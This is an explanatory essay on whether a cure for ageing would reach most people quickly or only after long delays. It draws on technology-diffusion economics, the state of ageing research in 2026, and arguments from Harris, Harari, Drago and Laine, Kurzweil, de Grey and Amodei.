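# Whether a cure for ageing would spread quickly across the world, or access would lag behind invention

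## What solving mortality means and how the spread of a technology is measured

Solving mortality, or curing ageing, means finding one or more treatments that keep a person's yearly risk of death near that of a healthy young adult. No such treatment exists. If one did, it might reach most of the world's people within a few years, or it might take decades, as electricity and clean water have. Economists have measured the spread of technologies since the 1950s, and their methods help in judging which is more likely. The answer also matters in debates about AI, because some people argue for developing AI fast by counting the lives a cure would save, assuming that everyone would get it.

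Under this definition people would still die of accidents, violence and some diseases, but their risk of death would stop rising with age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the yearly risk of death for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent. If a risk stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk, so a yearly risk of 0.07 per cent gives roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom uses this figure in an argument about when to build superintelligent AI. A risk of 0.05 per cent gives 2,000 years, and 0.08 per cent gives 1,250. At 0.07 per cent, about 93 in 100 people would survive the next century, and half would be dead within about a thousand years. These figures assume today's risks continue and are not forecasts, since nobody knows how dangerous roads, wars or viruses will be in the year 3000.

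To meet the definition, old people would need rejuvenation to bring their risk of death down to a young adult's, not just a halt to ageing. In rich countries, an 80-year-old has very roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying within the year. A drug that froze ageing at 80 would keep that chance constant, giving the person about 20 more years on average.

### How many deaths ageing causes

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day, or some 62 million a year. How many of these are due to ageing depends on how deaths are counted, because death certificates list heart disease, cancer or pneumonia and hardly ever old age. The most often repeated estimate comes from the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who in 2007 put the share at about two-thirds worldwide and up to nine-tenths in industrialised countries. Two-thirds would be about 113,000 deaths a day.

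As a rough check, if everyone had the young adult's yearly risk of death, 0.07 per cent, about 16,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people would die each day, 154,000 fewer than now. This difference overstates deaths from ageing because it includes the deaths of children under five, around 13,000 a day, and many deaths of younger adults from infections, childbirth and injuries in poor countries, none of which a cure for ageing would prevent. A fair range seems to be 110,000 to 140,000 a day. Part of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, because when a lifelong smoker dies of lung cancer at 70, both tobacco and age contributed, and there is no way to tell from data which to blame.

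### From invention to access

The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, and most of the benefits arrive only during diffusion. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, repeats a warning from earlier literature that even a clearly superior technology can spread slowly where institutions, infrastructure or incentives hinder it.

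A medicine has to pass more steps than most technologies. Its inventors show that it works in animals or a few patients, a company runs trials, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The company then applies for a licence and negotiates a price in one country after another, so the medicine first goes on sale at a different date in each. Coverage within a country can rise only after that, and how fast it rises depends on the delivery system: the clinics, staff, supply chains, records and money that get a treatment to people.

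Three measures track how a technology spreads. Adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. Launch lag applies only to medicines and runs from a drug's first sale anywhere to its first sale in that country, so it leaves out the years of trials. Coverage is the share of people needing a technology who have it. If a drug is on sale only in two private clinics in the capital, the country's adoption lag is over but coverage is close to zero.

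Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, compared with the richest countries. Fink and colleagues illustrate the gap with personal computers, whose use in Vietnam in 1994 had reached the US level of 1980. Measuring intensity adds little to measuring coverage for a one-off treatment such as an injection, which a person has either had or not. Intensity matters a great deal for a lifelong treatment, because someone who takes the pills for only three months a year counts as a user but may get little of the benefit.

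Electricity shows how large the gap between a technology's arrival and people's access to it can be. The dates below are based on adoption lags that Fink and colleagues estimated for 73 countries, so they are approximate and exclude countries with poor data.

| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Invention, as Fink and colleagues date it |
| 1931 | Average date of arrival, 49 years after invention |
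| 1953 | Electricity has arrived in nine-tenths of the countries |
| 1971 | It has arrived in practically all of them |
| Mid-2020s | Hundreds of millions of people still have no electricity at home |

They estimate that the intensity of electricity use, averaged over the same countries, is about 46 per cent of the level in advanced economies, even though almost every country had at least some electricity half a century ago.

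### The S-shaped curve

Within a country, the share of people who have adopted a technology usually follows an S. It starts almost flat, while a few rich, expert or adventurous people try the thing. It steepens as the price falls and ordinary users join, and it flattens again when only the reluctant and the hard to reach are left. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. The usual formula is the logistic:

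$$Y_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the share of potential users who have adopted by time $t$. The ceiling, $\delta_1$, is the share who will ever adopt, and it can be well below 100 per cent. $\delta_3$ sets the speed of adoption, and $\delta_2$ shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when $Y_t$ reaches half the ceiling, at $t = -\delta_2/\delta_3$. It takes about $4.4/\delta_3$ years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. Two countries can therefore differ in when adoption starts, how fast it rises and where it stops, and access to a cure for ageing could be unequal in any of these ways.

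Economists disagree about why adoption follows an S-curve. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology once they have learned about it from others, so the pace depends on how fast information spreads. In rank models, differences between users, such as size or skill, make the technology worth adopting for some before others. Hardly anyone would need to hear about a cure for ageing by word of mouth, so if it spread slowly, the likelier causes would be price, supply and delivery.

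The logistic curve describes how many have adopted a technology, but it fits badly when the measure includes how much each adopter uses it. Later work on long-run diffusion therefore estimates the adoption lag and the intensity of use separately. World coverage is a sum of national curves with different starting dates, so it need not follow an S-shaped curve.

### What "quickly" could mean

There is no agreed standard for how quickly a treatment must spread to count as fast. One usable measure is the time from the first sale anywhere until half of the people who need the treatment have it. Values of 5, 10 and 40 years cover most of what people have in mind. The table applies the logistic curve to each, assuming that the roughly five billion people aged over 25 need the treatment, that 1 per cent of them have it at the start, and that all of them eventually get it.

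| Years to reach half | Years to reach 90 per cent | New people treated in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 7 | about 1.1 billion |
| 10 | about 15 | about 570 million |
| 40 | about 59 | about 145 million |

Bostrom rounds the average remaining life of people alive today to 40 years, the difference between a life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. A cure that took 40 years to reach half the world would come too late for many people now in middle age. Five or ten years would be fast for almost any technology. In the five-year case, health systems would have to start more than a billion people on a new treatment in a single year and, if the treatment is lifelong, keep supplying everyone who had already started.

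### Ageing medicine in late 2026

No treatment has yet been shown to extend human lifespan by slowing ageing. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* (Grycan, Zyśk et al., 2026) reviews the main candidates, including the diabetes drug metformin, the immunosuppressant rapamycin, and senolytics, which clear damaged cells that have stopped dividing. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice even when treatment starts late in life, but human trials of it have mostly measured safety or effects on particular diseases. Many medicines do help people live longer. At a May 2026 meeting, the ageing researcher Nir Barzilai credited SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, with cutting mortality by around 40 per cent. But that evidence concerns disease and does not show that the drugs slow ageing.

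The meeting was about regulation, and its record, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), describes a field whose treatments still have no route to market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved nothing for ageing as such, and no blood test or other marker of ageing is accepted as a substitute for clinical results in a trial. In 2015 the agency discussed the design of TAME, a trial of metformin against age-related disease, with the trial's investigators. Grycan and colleagues still described the trial as "planned" in 2026.

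Time is a large part of the difficulty. *Healthy life extension*, a March 2026 article, acknowledges that human trials cannot wait for death as their main endpoint. At the May meeting, David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine suggested enrolling very many people and comparing death rates over a short period. If a drug cut 70-year-olds' yearly risk of death by a fifth, from about 2 per cent to 1.6, the standard formula implies that a trial would need around 630 deaths to detect the difference reliably. That means following some 12,000 people for three years, which is feasible but expensive, and would still reveal little about the effects of decades of treatment.

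Companies mostly seek approval to treat a recognised disease instead. Eric Morgen of the biotechnology firm BioAge Labs told the meeting that developers do this first and leave their broader aims for later. The first real ageing drug might then be approved only for patients with one illness, and healthy people could wait years longer for it.

The Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) took this route in a safety trial of ER-100, a gene therapy for diseases of the optic nerve, and announced in June 2026 that it had treated the first participant. The therapy is meant to return old cells to a younger state by switching on some of the genes that can turn an adult cell back into an embryo-like one. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that by October three people had received it and two showed early signs of better vision. Griffin (2026), in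 *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, advises caution because there was no control group, the data covered eight weeks, and people often do better on these vision tests because they have taken them before.

Evidence from the other trials is also early. Griffin reports that in a randomised trial of a senolytic combination in 31 patients with scarred, fatty livers, scarring improved in 47 per cent of treated patients against 7 per cent on placebo, or about eight people against one. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that its maker designed with AI, lowered the predicted age of 43 patients after 12 weeks on all six "ageing clocks" that researchers applied (The News International, *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds*, 2026). These clocks are computer models that estimate age from proteins in the blood (Öz, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger,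 Study Shows*, 2026). Lung disease can also change the blood, and Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, points to the problem of telling slower ageing apart from successful treatment of the lungs.

University of Utah Health's *A New Chapter in Healthy Aging* (2026) describes XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition for treatments that keep older people functioning well. XPRIZE expected at least ten teams to begin one-year trials in 2026, and a data centre at the University of Utah will judge the results. The US government's research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $144 million to a parallel effort. One-year trials can show whether people get stronger or think faster, but not whether they live longer.

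The form of an eventual cure is still uncertain, and health systems would have to deliver the candidates in very different ways. Metformin is a cheap pill that people would take for life. With ER-100, a specialist gives one injection into the eye, and the patient then takes an oral antibiotic for 56 days to switch the new genes on. ER-100 treats only the eye.

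## The case that access lags behind invention

People who expect a long delay mostly accept that medicine might one day stop ageing. They doubt that the treatment would then reach most people soon, because much simpler things have not. In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cheap, proven, life-saving technologies reached the world's poorest people only generations after they became practical, and some have still not reached all of them.
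2. Money, institutions and politics caused most of the delay. The knowledge was already there.
3. A cure for ageing would meet the same obstacles.
4. So inventing a cure would not, for a long time, save most of the people who would otherwise die of ageing.

Clean water and electricity are the usual examples of access lagging behind invention. Someone could accept both examples and still reject the conclusion that a cure for ageing would spread slowly, on the grounds that a pill is easier to deliver than a water main or that the world has become better at delivery. The case for a lag therefore depends mainly on the claim that a cure would meet the same obstacles.

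### Who makes the argument

People often raise this argument in reply to those who want AI developed quickly for the sake of medicine. In a 2023 essay, *The costs of caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the hope that AI might supply hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with today's tens of thousands of leading ones. She still wanted development to slow down because of the risk of catastrophe. One reader asked why the companies owning such systems would care for the poor and the sick. The reader pointed out that cures for many of the worst diseases already exist, yet people still die of them because they cannot pay. Unless power shifted too, the reader expected AI to bring slightly longer lives for the rich and bigger houses for the middle classes. Another commenter noted that designing a Covid-19 vaccine took very little time, but testing, making and distributing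 it took much longer.

Journalists who write about longevity start-ups tend to reach the same conclusion with less argument. Gizmodo's *Life Extension Could Be a Threat to Human Existence*, an article about the billions that Jeff Bezos and other technology investors have put into the field, claims that the benefits of medical advances "generally go to the most privileged" and warns of a permanent ruling class. It also quotes the businessman Phil Cleary, who predicts a world of "posh, privileged zombies", most of them white middle-class people who could afford the drugs. Cleary's prediction is much milder than the article's, because the middle classes of rich countries number hundreds of millions. A drug that all of them bought would be a mass-market product, with makers of cheap copies waiting for the patent to expire.

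The product designer Joe Macleod, in *Rich Saviour Removes Death. And We All Suffer*, calls delivering cures the hardest part of saving lives, harder than discovering them. His example is polio, which was still paralysing 1,000 children a day across 125 countries in 1988, although a vaccine had existed since 1955. Polio also shows that such a lag can end, since Macleod adds that sustained immunisation has cut the disease by 99 per cent. A 2023 article in Spanish, *Bioethics and the right of access to health care*, describes a world in which some people are used to multiple organ transplants while thousands elsewhere die every day of problems that basic health measures would prevent.

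### Would a cure for ageing meet the same obstacles?

How far access would lag depends partly on which obstacle mattered most in the past. If it was money, a cure that cost a few dollars a year would largely avoid the problem. If it was a shortage of nurses, clinics and working supply chains, even a free drug could sit in a warehouse. *Beyond GLP-1*, a 2026 article on the new drugs for diabetes and obesity, lists high prices, manufacturing limits, insurance rules and uneven health systems, and warns that they can "transform biological efficacy into limited population impact". Even free advice spreads unevenly. Tanatarova, in *Who Can Afford Longevity?*, reports that only 35.4 per cent of American adults below the poverty line get the recommended amount of exercise in their leisure time, and that the share rises with income. Long working hours explain some of this, as does the physical work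 that many poorer people do all day, which the figure leaves out.

*Intimations of Immortality*, by the philosopher John Harris (2002), is the clearest early statement of the pessimistic view. Harris expected life extension to be expensive, "confined to a minority of the population" even in technologically advanced countries, and effectively out of reach in poor ones. Mortals and "immortals" would live side by side, within rich countries and across the world. He based this forecast on treatments that would certainly be expensive, namely repeated infusions of stem cells programmed to colonise each organ, and genetic changes to embryos, which would require assisted reproduction. The forecast is much weaker if the treatment turns out to be a tablet.

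Harris also thought that longer life would probably arrive as a side effect of treating heart disease, cancer and dementia. Companies now seek approval for one disease at a time, which is consistent with his prediction. If he is right, access is more likely to lag, because the cure would reach people through the same hospitals and insurance schemes that already leave many people with those diseases untreated.

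Current prices give some support to both sides. *Bridging expectations and science*, a 2025 review of longevity medicine, cites two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, Casgevy at $2.2 million per patient and Lyfgenia at $3.1 million. At Casgevy's price, treating everyone over 25 for ageing would cost around ninety times what the world produces in a year. But these prices are a poor guide to the price of a therapy that everybody needs, because the developer of a rare-disease therapy has to recover its costs from a few thousand patients.

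*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) counts 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened the lives of mice in a US government testing programme. Among them are captopril, a blood pressure medicine, acarbose, a diabetes medicine, and glycine, an amino acid, all of which are old and off patent. None of the 14 comes near a cure for ageing. The best result was a 29 per cent longer median life, in male mice given rapamycin and acarbose together. But if a cure came from this research, price might not be much of a barrier.

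Austad and colleagues also report that most of the drugs worked even when the mice were already in late middle age. If the same held in people, someone who waited 15 years for a treatment would still benefit from it, provided they lived that long. Such a delay would kill many old people, but most people now alive could still be saved. The argument's conclusion holds as stated only if the lag lasts several decades.

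A philosopher writing in the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018) offers television as a counterexample, since sets were once a toy for the wealthy and now even poor families own one. Television did spread this way, but a household can buy a set in a shop, without a diagnosis or monitoring for side effects. Better evidence against the lag would be a medicine that patients must keep taking and that reached most of the people who needed it in poor countries within about ten years of its first sale. Several such cases, or a steady shortening of launch lags in recent decades, would undermine the claim that a cure must face the same obstacles as earlier medicines.

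People who expect access to lag rarely argue for banning a cure. Harris compares the situation to twins with cancer, only one of whom can be cured. Nobody would refuse to treat that twin out of fairness to the other. A lag would, however, affect how many lives an early cure would save, and so how much risk is worth taking to get one early.

### What the public expects

Most Americans seem to share the pessimists' forecast. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* surveyed 2,012 adults by telephone in March and April 2013 about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 66 per cent expected only wealthy people to have access, and 79 per cent agreed that everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them, so at least 45 per cent held both views. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

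*Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports similar results from a newer poll of 1,000 US adults, conducted by the agency FINN Partners for *National Geographic*. About two-thirds worried that life-extending treatments would go only to the extremely wealthy, and 62 per cent thought governments should not fund longevity research until everyone had guaranteed basic health care. The figures are close to those from 2013, but they do not measure a trend because Pew asked what people expected and the newer survey asked what worried them.

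The worry seems less prominent in Russia. *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* ("Increasing life expectancy"), a July 2026 poll by the Public Opinion Foundation (ФОМ), covered attitudes to living to 120 or 150. The risks people named most often were overpopulation (13 per cent), illness and frailty (12 per cent) and the burden on pensions (7 per cent).

These polls are poor evidence about what would happen, since respondents know no more than anyone else about how governments and drug companies would behave. They are more useful as evidence of demand. In 2013 only 38 per cent of Americans said they would want the treatments, and 56 per cent said they would not. If people acted on those answers, coverage would stop at around two-fifths however good the delivery system was. But they probably would not, since more than half of the sample had never heard of the idea before the call, and 68 per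 cent guessed that most other people would want the treatments. In the 2026 survey, 61 per cent said they would pause their biological age if they could.

### The stronger claim, that exclusion could be permanent

In the argument from lag, poor people get the cure eventually, but some writers think they might never get it. One way this could happen is for a long delay to become permanent. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), uneven access to new technology helps entrench global inequality over time. With a cure for ageing the effect could be extreme, because the people treated first would keep saving and investing for centuries. At a 3 per cent real return, savings grow about nineteenfold in a hundred years.

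The main way access could lag, though, concerns why states provide health care at all. In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that there were "peculiar reasons" why twentieth-century medicine spread to nearly everyone. Armies needed millions of healthy soldiers, and factories needed millions of healthy workers. If machines take over both jobs, he said, it may be that "people will lose their military and economic value, and medicine will follow." He called this a possibility to take seriously, not a prophecy. Kahneman wondered whether mass unemployment would lead to conflict. Harari replied that people whom neither the army nor the economy needs have little power, and that the peasant uprisings of the Middle Ages all failed.

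In *The Post-Human World* (Thompson, 2017), Harari said the Scandinavian countries might keep their welfare states out of habit, but doubted that Nigeria, South Africa or China would.

Harari's second argument is weaker when applied to ageing. He told Kahneman that twentieth-century medicine was an egalitarian project because it healed the sick, bringing everyone back to a norm, whereas upgrading healthy people favours an elite because there is no norm to reach. But a cure for ageing does have a norm, the young adult's risk of death, and a billionaire who has reached it has nothing more to buy from this treatment.

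Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They compare a country living off AI to one living off oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, since it does not need their taxes. They argue that AI would be worse because it does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that even oil states depend on.

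Drago and Laine's own evidence is mixed. Drawing on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, they compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had been governed by a single ruler since the 1970s, and they earned similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while the comparable figure in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved over $300,000 per citizen. A state that does not need its people's labour can evidently still look after them. Eibl and Hertog's explanation for Oman is that its rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

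Rich states also support retired people without needing their work. Governments spend far more on an average 80-year-old's health than on a 30-year-old's, which is hard to explain if they provide care only to maintain the supply of workers and soldiers. But old people vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. The case for a permanent lag therefore depends on ordinary people losing their political power as well as their jobs.

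### The reply that exclusion would take malice

In online debate about Bostrom's paper, some people argued that the powerful used to gain by keeping others poor because they wanted cheap labour, and that this gain disappears if machines do everything better. They said merely selfish people will help others when it costs almost nothing or gets a building named after them, so withholding a nearly free treatment from billions of people would take active malice. Others answered that the powerful want to dominate as well as to be rich, and that history has many examples of this desire causing harm.

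In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for countries to serve their citizens, but thinks the world might be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution would be enough. He is more optimistic in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from January 2026, where he points out that some of the oligarchs who might end up owning everything have already pledged a tenth of their wealth to charity. A little redistribution would go far if the cure is cheap. At $100 per person a year, treating five billion people would cost $500 billion, less than half of one per cent of what the world produces today.

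The reply is a good answer to the worry about deliberate exclusion but a much weaker answer to the worry about neglect. Children die today for lack of cheap vaccines, though hardly anyone wants them to, because the people with money are busy with other things and nobody has built the clinic. So the treatment would have to be nearly free to deliver as well as nearly free to make. Even without malice, a ruler might want to control a lifelong treatment in order to be able to withdraw it from opponents. A one-off treatment would not give a ruler this power over people who had already received it.

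Some of the debate about a "permanent underclass" has little to do with medicine. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post, criticises a scenario in which a few people end up owning whole galaxies while the underclass is rich by 2026 standards. People in that underclass could well have been cured of ageing, so inequality could last for ever without anyone being shut out of treatment.

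Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to see whether the permanent version is coming true. In 2022 it was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country. If it rose towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would be losing their financial reason to care about citizens' health. If it rose that far and governments kept expanding health care for people without jobs, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

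## The case that a cure for ageing would spread quickly

People who expect a cure for ageing to spread quickly think it would differ from clean water and electricity, which took generations to spread. Nearly everyone would want it, and the people who control access would mostly gain by widening it, which was not true of piped water. Companies would win customers, politicians would win votes, and finance ministers would get workers in place of patients and pensioners.

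Many of these arguments began as replies to the charge that only the rich would ever get treatment. Several of them support the claim that a cure would eventually reach ordinary people, but not the harder claim that it would reach a village in Malawi within ten years.

### A market of billions

A cure for ageing would have more potential customers than any existing medicine. According to *SENSible Question*, an article from SENS Research Foundation, the charity that de Grey co-founded, treatments for ageing would benefit everyone who is middle-aged or older, which today means around three billion people. The Pew poll suggests weaker demand, but people may answer differently in a phone survey at 45 than when they are seeing a cardiologist at 75. Demand alone does not bring a seller, however, just as everyone without clean water wants it but most of them cannot pay for the pipes.

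When a supporter worried that investors such as Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman would keep the treatments for themselves, the charity replied that hoarding would "ruin their investment". Drug companies constantly look for new users, and sometimes push drugs on people who do not need them. Rich people dominate the early funding because start-ups are risky and US rules keep most small savers out. Rich investors also backed electric cars and glucose monitors early on, and nobody hoarded those. Some of the money comes as donations, which give donors no share in the results. For example, technology investors have helped pay for a trial of rapamycin in dogs, and since that drug is off patent, no company could monopolise it if the trial succeeded.

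There are other reasons to doubt that a small group would secretly keep a cure to itself. Nobody can know that a treatment is safe until thousands of people have taken it, so even a selfish billionaire would need a large trial first. A company that wants a patent must publish how its invention works, and the patent expires about 20 years after filing.

But a company tries to make the most money, which may not mean selling to the most people. Suppose one company has a monopoly on a treatment that costs almost nothing to make. The figures below are invented.

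| Price per year | People who would pay it | Revenue at that single price |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100 million | $2 trillion |
| $1,000 | 1 billion | $1 trillion |
| $100 | 5 billion | $500 billion |

With one world price, the company would charge $20,000 and leave out 98 per cent of the people who want the treatment. It would earn more by charging each group what that group can pay, which would bring in about $3.3 trillion and treat everyone. So the profit motive can produce wide access, but only if cheap doses are not resold in rich countries and rich governments do not insist on the poor countries' price. A company that fears either has a reason to launch late in poor countries, or not at all.

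SENS Research Foundation also says earlier critics contradicted themselves by claiming both that only the rich would get the treatment and that it would overcrowd the planet. Both claims could be true if the rich got it first and everyone else got it 40 years later, as people who expect access to lag predict.

### Falling prices

The best-known argument about price comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2014 Joseph Ting, an Australian public health academic, wrote to him that people who could not afford enhancements might be outlived and exploited by those who could. In their exchange, published as *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014), Kurzweil replied that only the rich can afford a technology while it does not work very well, and that by the time someone has perfected it, it is "almost free". He gave the example of mobile phones, which had been a luxury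 15 years earlier and by then numbered about six billion. He put deflation in information technology at about 50 per cent, evidently meaning per year. At that rate, a treatment launched at $2.2 million, the price of the sickle cell therapy Casgevy, would cost less than $100 after 15 years.

In a passage that the blog Techparade (2010) reposted, Kurzweil went further and predicted that the gap between early and late adopters of information technology would shrink within two decades from ten years to a couple of years. He also expected that in the 2020s people would routinely have nanobots, microscopic robots that keep them healthy, in their bloodstreams. Nobody has them in late 2026, so his dates for medical technology deserve little weight.

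Two articles by supporters of ageing research add to the argument. *Rejuvenation Biotechnology is Not Only for the Rich* argues that early buyers serve as test subjects, and that the premium they pay helps developers recover their costs. *The Persistent Mistaken Belief that Rejuvenation Will Be Only for the Wealthy* (2014), a post on the blog Fight Aging!, predicts that treatments will become cheap once they are past their early, unreliable stage because, unlike surgery, they would not occupy a team of rare specialists for most of a day. That would be true of a tablet, but less so of an injection into the eye such as ER-100.

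The direct objection is that medicine prices do not fall as computer chip prices do. While a patent lasts, the price of a pill depends mostly on what buyers will pay and hardly at all on what it costs to make. David Wood, a futurist who campaigns for longer healthy lives, cites American research in *Choose radical healthy longevity for all* (Wood, 2025) in which the cost of treatment with the newest cancer pills rose sixfold over 14 years, after inflation. The price of insulin tripled over 11 years. These prices rose by 10 to 14 per cent a year, compared with Kurzweil's fall of 50 per cent. Rich patients also don't usually buy a version that works badly, because regulators try to keep such versions off the market. Casgevy, for example, works well for most patients, but most of the world's health systems could not pay its price.

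Kurzweil's argument is much stronger once a drug's patent expires, because copies of a simple pill can then sell for a few cents. Patents typically have 10 to 15 years left when a drug goes on sale. If the cure is a tablet, falling prices are therefore a good reason to expect poor countries to wait about that long, rather than several generations.

Ting accepted the point about phones but replied that a gap in quality remains. Rich people bought the latest iPhone, while the average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa got a much cheaper phone, often with slow networks and limited coverage. A worse treatment for ageing would mean fewer years of life. Someone whose older version left them with a yearly risk of death of 0.5 per cent would live another 200 years on average, against about 1,400 at a young adult's risk, yet both would appear as treated in coverage statistics. Still, 200 years would give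 the person with the older version a long time to get the better one.

### Voters and treasuries

Wood also sets out the political argument that a treatment preventing the diseases of old age would be so valuable, and would save so much on care, that no sensible party could refuse to fund it and expect to stay in office. He does not think this guarantees universal access, because a group can win power, stop listening to voters and cancel the next election. He regards universal access and extreme inequality as equally real possibilities, and wants people to campaign for universal access.

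*Rejuvenation Biotechnology is Not Only for the Rich* points out that most countries already have universal health care, paid for by taxes. But a right to care doesn't guarantee getting it, and some 4.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries lack essential health services, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Beneficial Deployments Team Supports AI Health Data for 4.6 Billion People*. Voters also press for their own access and seldom for other people's. While supply was short, elected governments would buy for their own citizens first, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, so pressure from German voters could speed up access in Germany and delay it in Ghana.

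De Grey thinks economics alone would force governments to act. In an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on Recent Progress and Future Economics in Rejuvenation Research* (2016), he said that the therapies would "pay for themselves in no time at all", and that even for a country as averse to tax as the United States it would be "economically suicidal" not to pay up front so that everyone got them as soon as possible. In comments reposted by the blog Science and Technology Stuff, he argued that looking after people as they decline costs trillions of dollars, while preventing the decline might cost only billions, and that people who stayed able-bodied into their 80s and 90s could keep adding to a country's wealth. The Russian site Vechnaya Molodost (2020) reported that he doubted anyone would restrict access, since wide distribution would benefit both companies and states.

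The argument that treating ageing would save governments money is strongest where the state already pays for old people's care and pensions. A government that pays for neither would save little, and in many poor countries families do most of the caring. Even in rich countries, the saving would depend on the price of the treatment and on people agreeing to retire much later.

De Grey does not seem to trust governments to act in their own interest in time. In the interview extract in Fight Aging!'s *Those Who Reject Rejuvenation Research and Longer Lives* (2018), he predicts "complete pandemonium" when the public realises that a cure is coming, because governments will have ignored the warnings. A government without plans is unlikely to have ordered doses or trained staff.

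### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed forecast of fast access comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes what might happen in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei guesses that these systems would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those 5 to 10 years. One result might be a human lifespan of about 150, which could give most people now alive enough time to benefit from later treatments and live as long as they want, though he says this may not be biologically possible.

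Amodei expects medical discoveries to reach use fairly smoothly. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months because the effect was large. He contrasts medicine with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which regulation and misplaced fears held back. Medicines are slow to develop, but "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used."

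That describes rich countries fairly well but the world as a whole poorly, as Amodei acknowledges later in the essay, where he says many existing health interventions have still not reached everyone. He puts annual income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. He is less confident that AI can fix these problems than that it can invent new technologies.

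He forecasts that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He notes that top-down campaigns have already eradicated smallpox, and that AI could improve the modelling and logistics of such campaigns and direct money to the most effective charities. Some inventions also simplify delivery. One dose of a malaria vaccine could replace treatment for every new infection, and altered mosquitoes might remove the need to treat people one by one. He says all this would take "a huge effort" in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, and that AI developers and governments should contribute. Even then, poor countries might still trail rich ones, but he suggests aiming to make them at least substantially healthier than rich countries are today.

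The forecast implies a faster spread than it first appears to, because its 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, not when a company first sells a particular treatment. If researchers took five years to find a cure for ageing, even the 10-year figure would leave only five years for it to reach the poorest countries, which is about as fast as the five-year case described earlier.

For ageing, though, the forecast is less encouraging than it seems. Half of all health benefits could arrive as vaccines and mosquito control, the examples he gives, before the cure for ageing does.

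He also hopes that poor countries will become more able to pay. In what he calls a dream scenario, their economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Only the end of that range fits the figures. China's income per person is about $13,000. At 20 per cent growth, an income of $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, or less than $10,000 after ten allowing for the region's population growth.

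Amodei considers it a valid worry that in rich countries longer life will be "only for the rich". He is more hopeful there because markets tend to bring prices down, governments are better able to run universal programmes, and he expects citizens to demand access, though he does not assume those demands would succeed.

His remaining worry is about people who refuse treatment. Those least able to make good decisions might turn down the technologies that would help them decide better, and so fall further behind. He thinks coercion would be wrong, but he expects the problem to fade because people often object loudly to a new technology and then adopt it when the choice is their own. Measles is a reason for caution about that expectation. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026), a website that follows his predictions, links to a November 2026 UN report that the United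 States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles-free status, although measles deaths were at a historic low. A cure for ageing might meet less resistance than a childhood vaccine, since people would be choosing for themselves, could see the effects of old age, and could change their minds later.

### What Amodei has written in 2026

In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) listed a great increase in human lifespan among the rapid changes that could be good but might go badly wrong. Some of his other remarks weaken his earlier case for wide access. He described a possible "geographic inequality" in which wealth gathers in Silicon Valley and leaves the rest of the world behind. He also worried that democracy may stop working if the economy no longer needs ordinary people, which is close to Drago and Laine's argument. His 2024 case had relied on citizens demanding the treatment.

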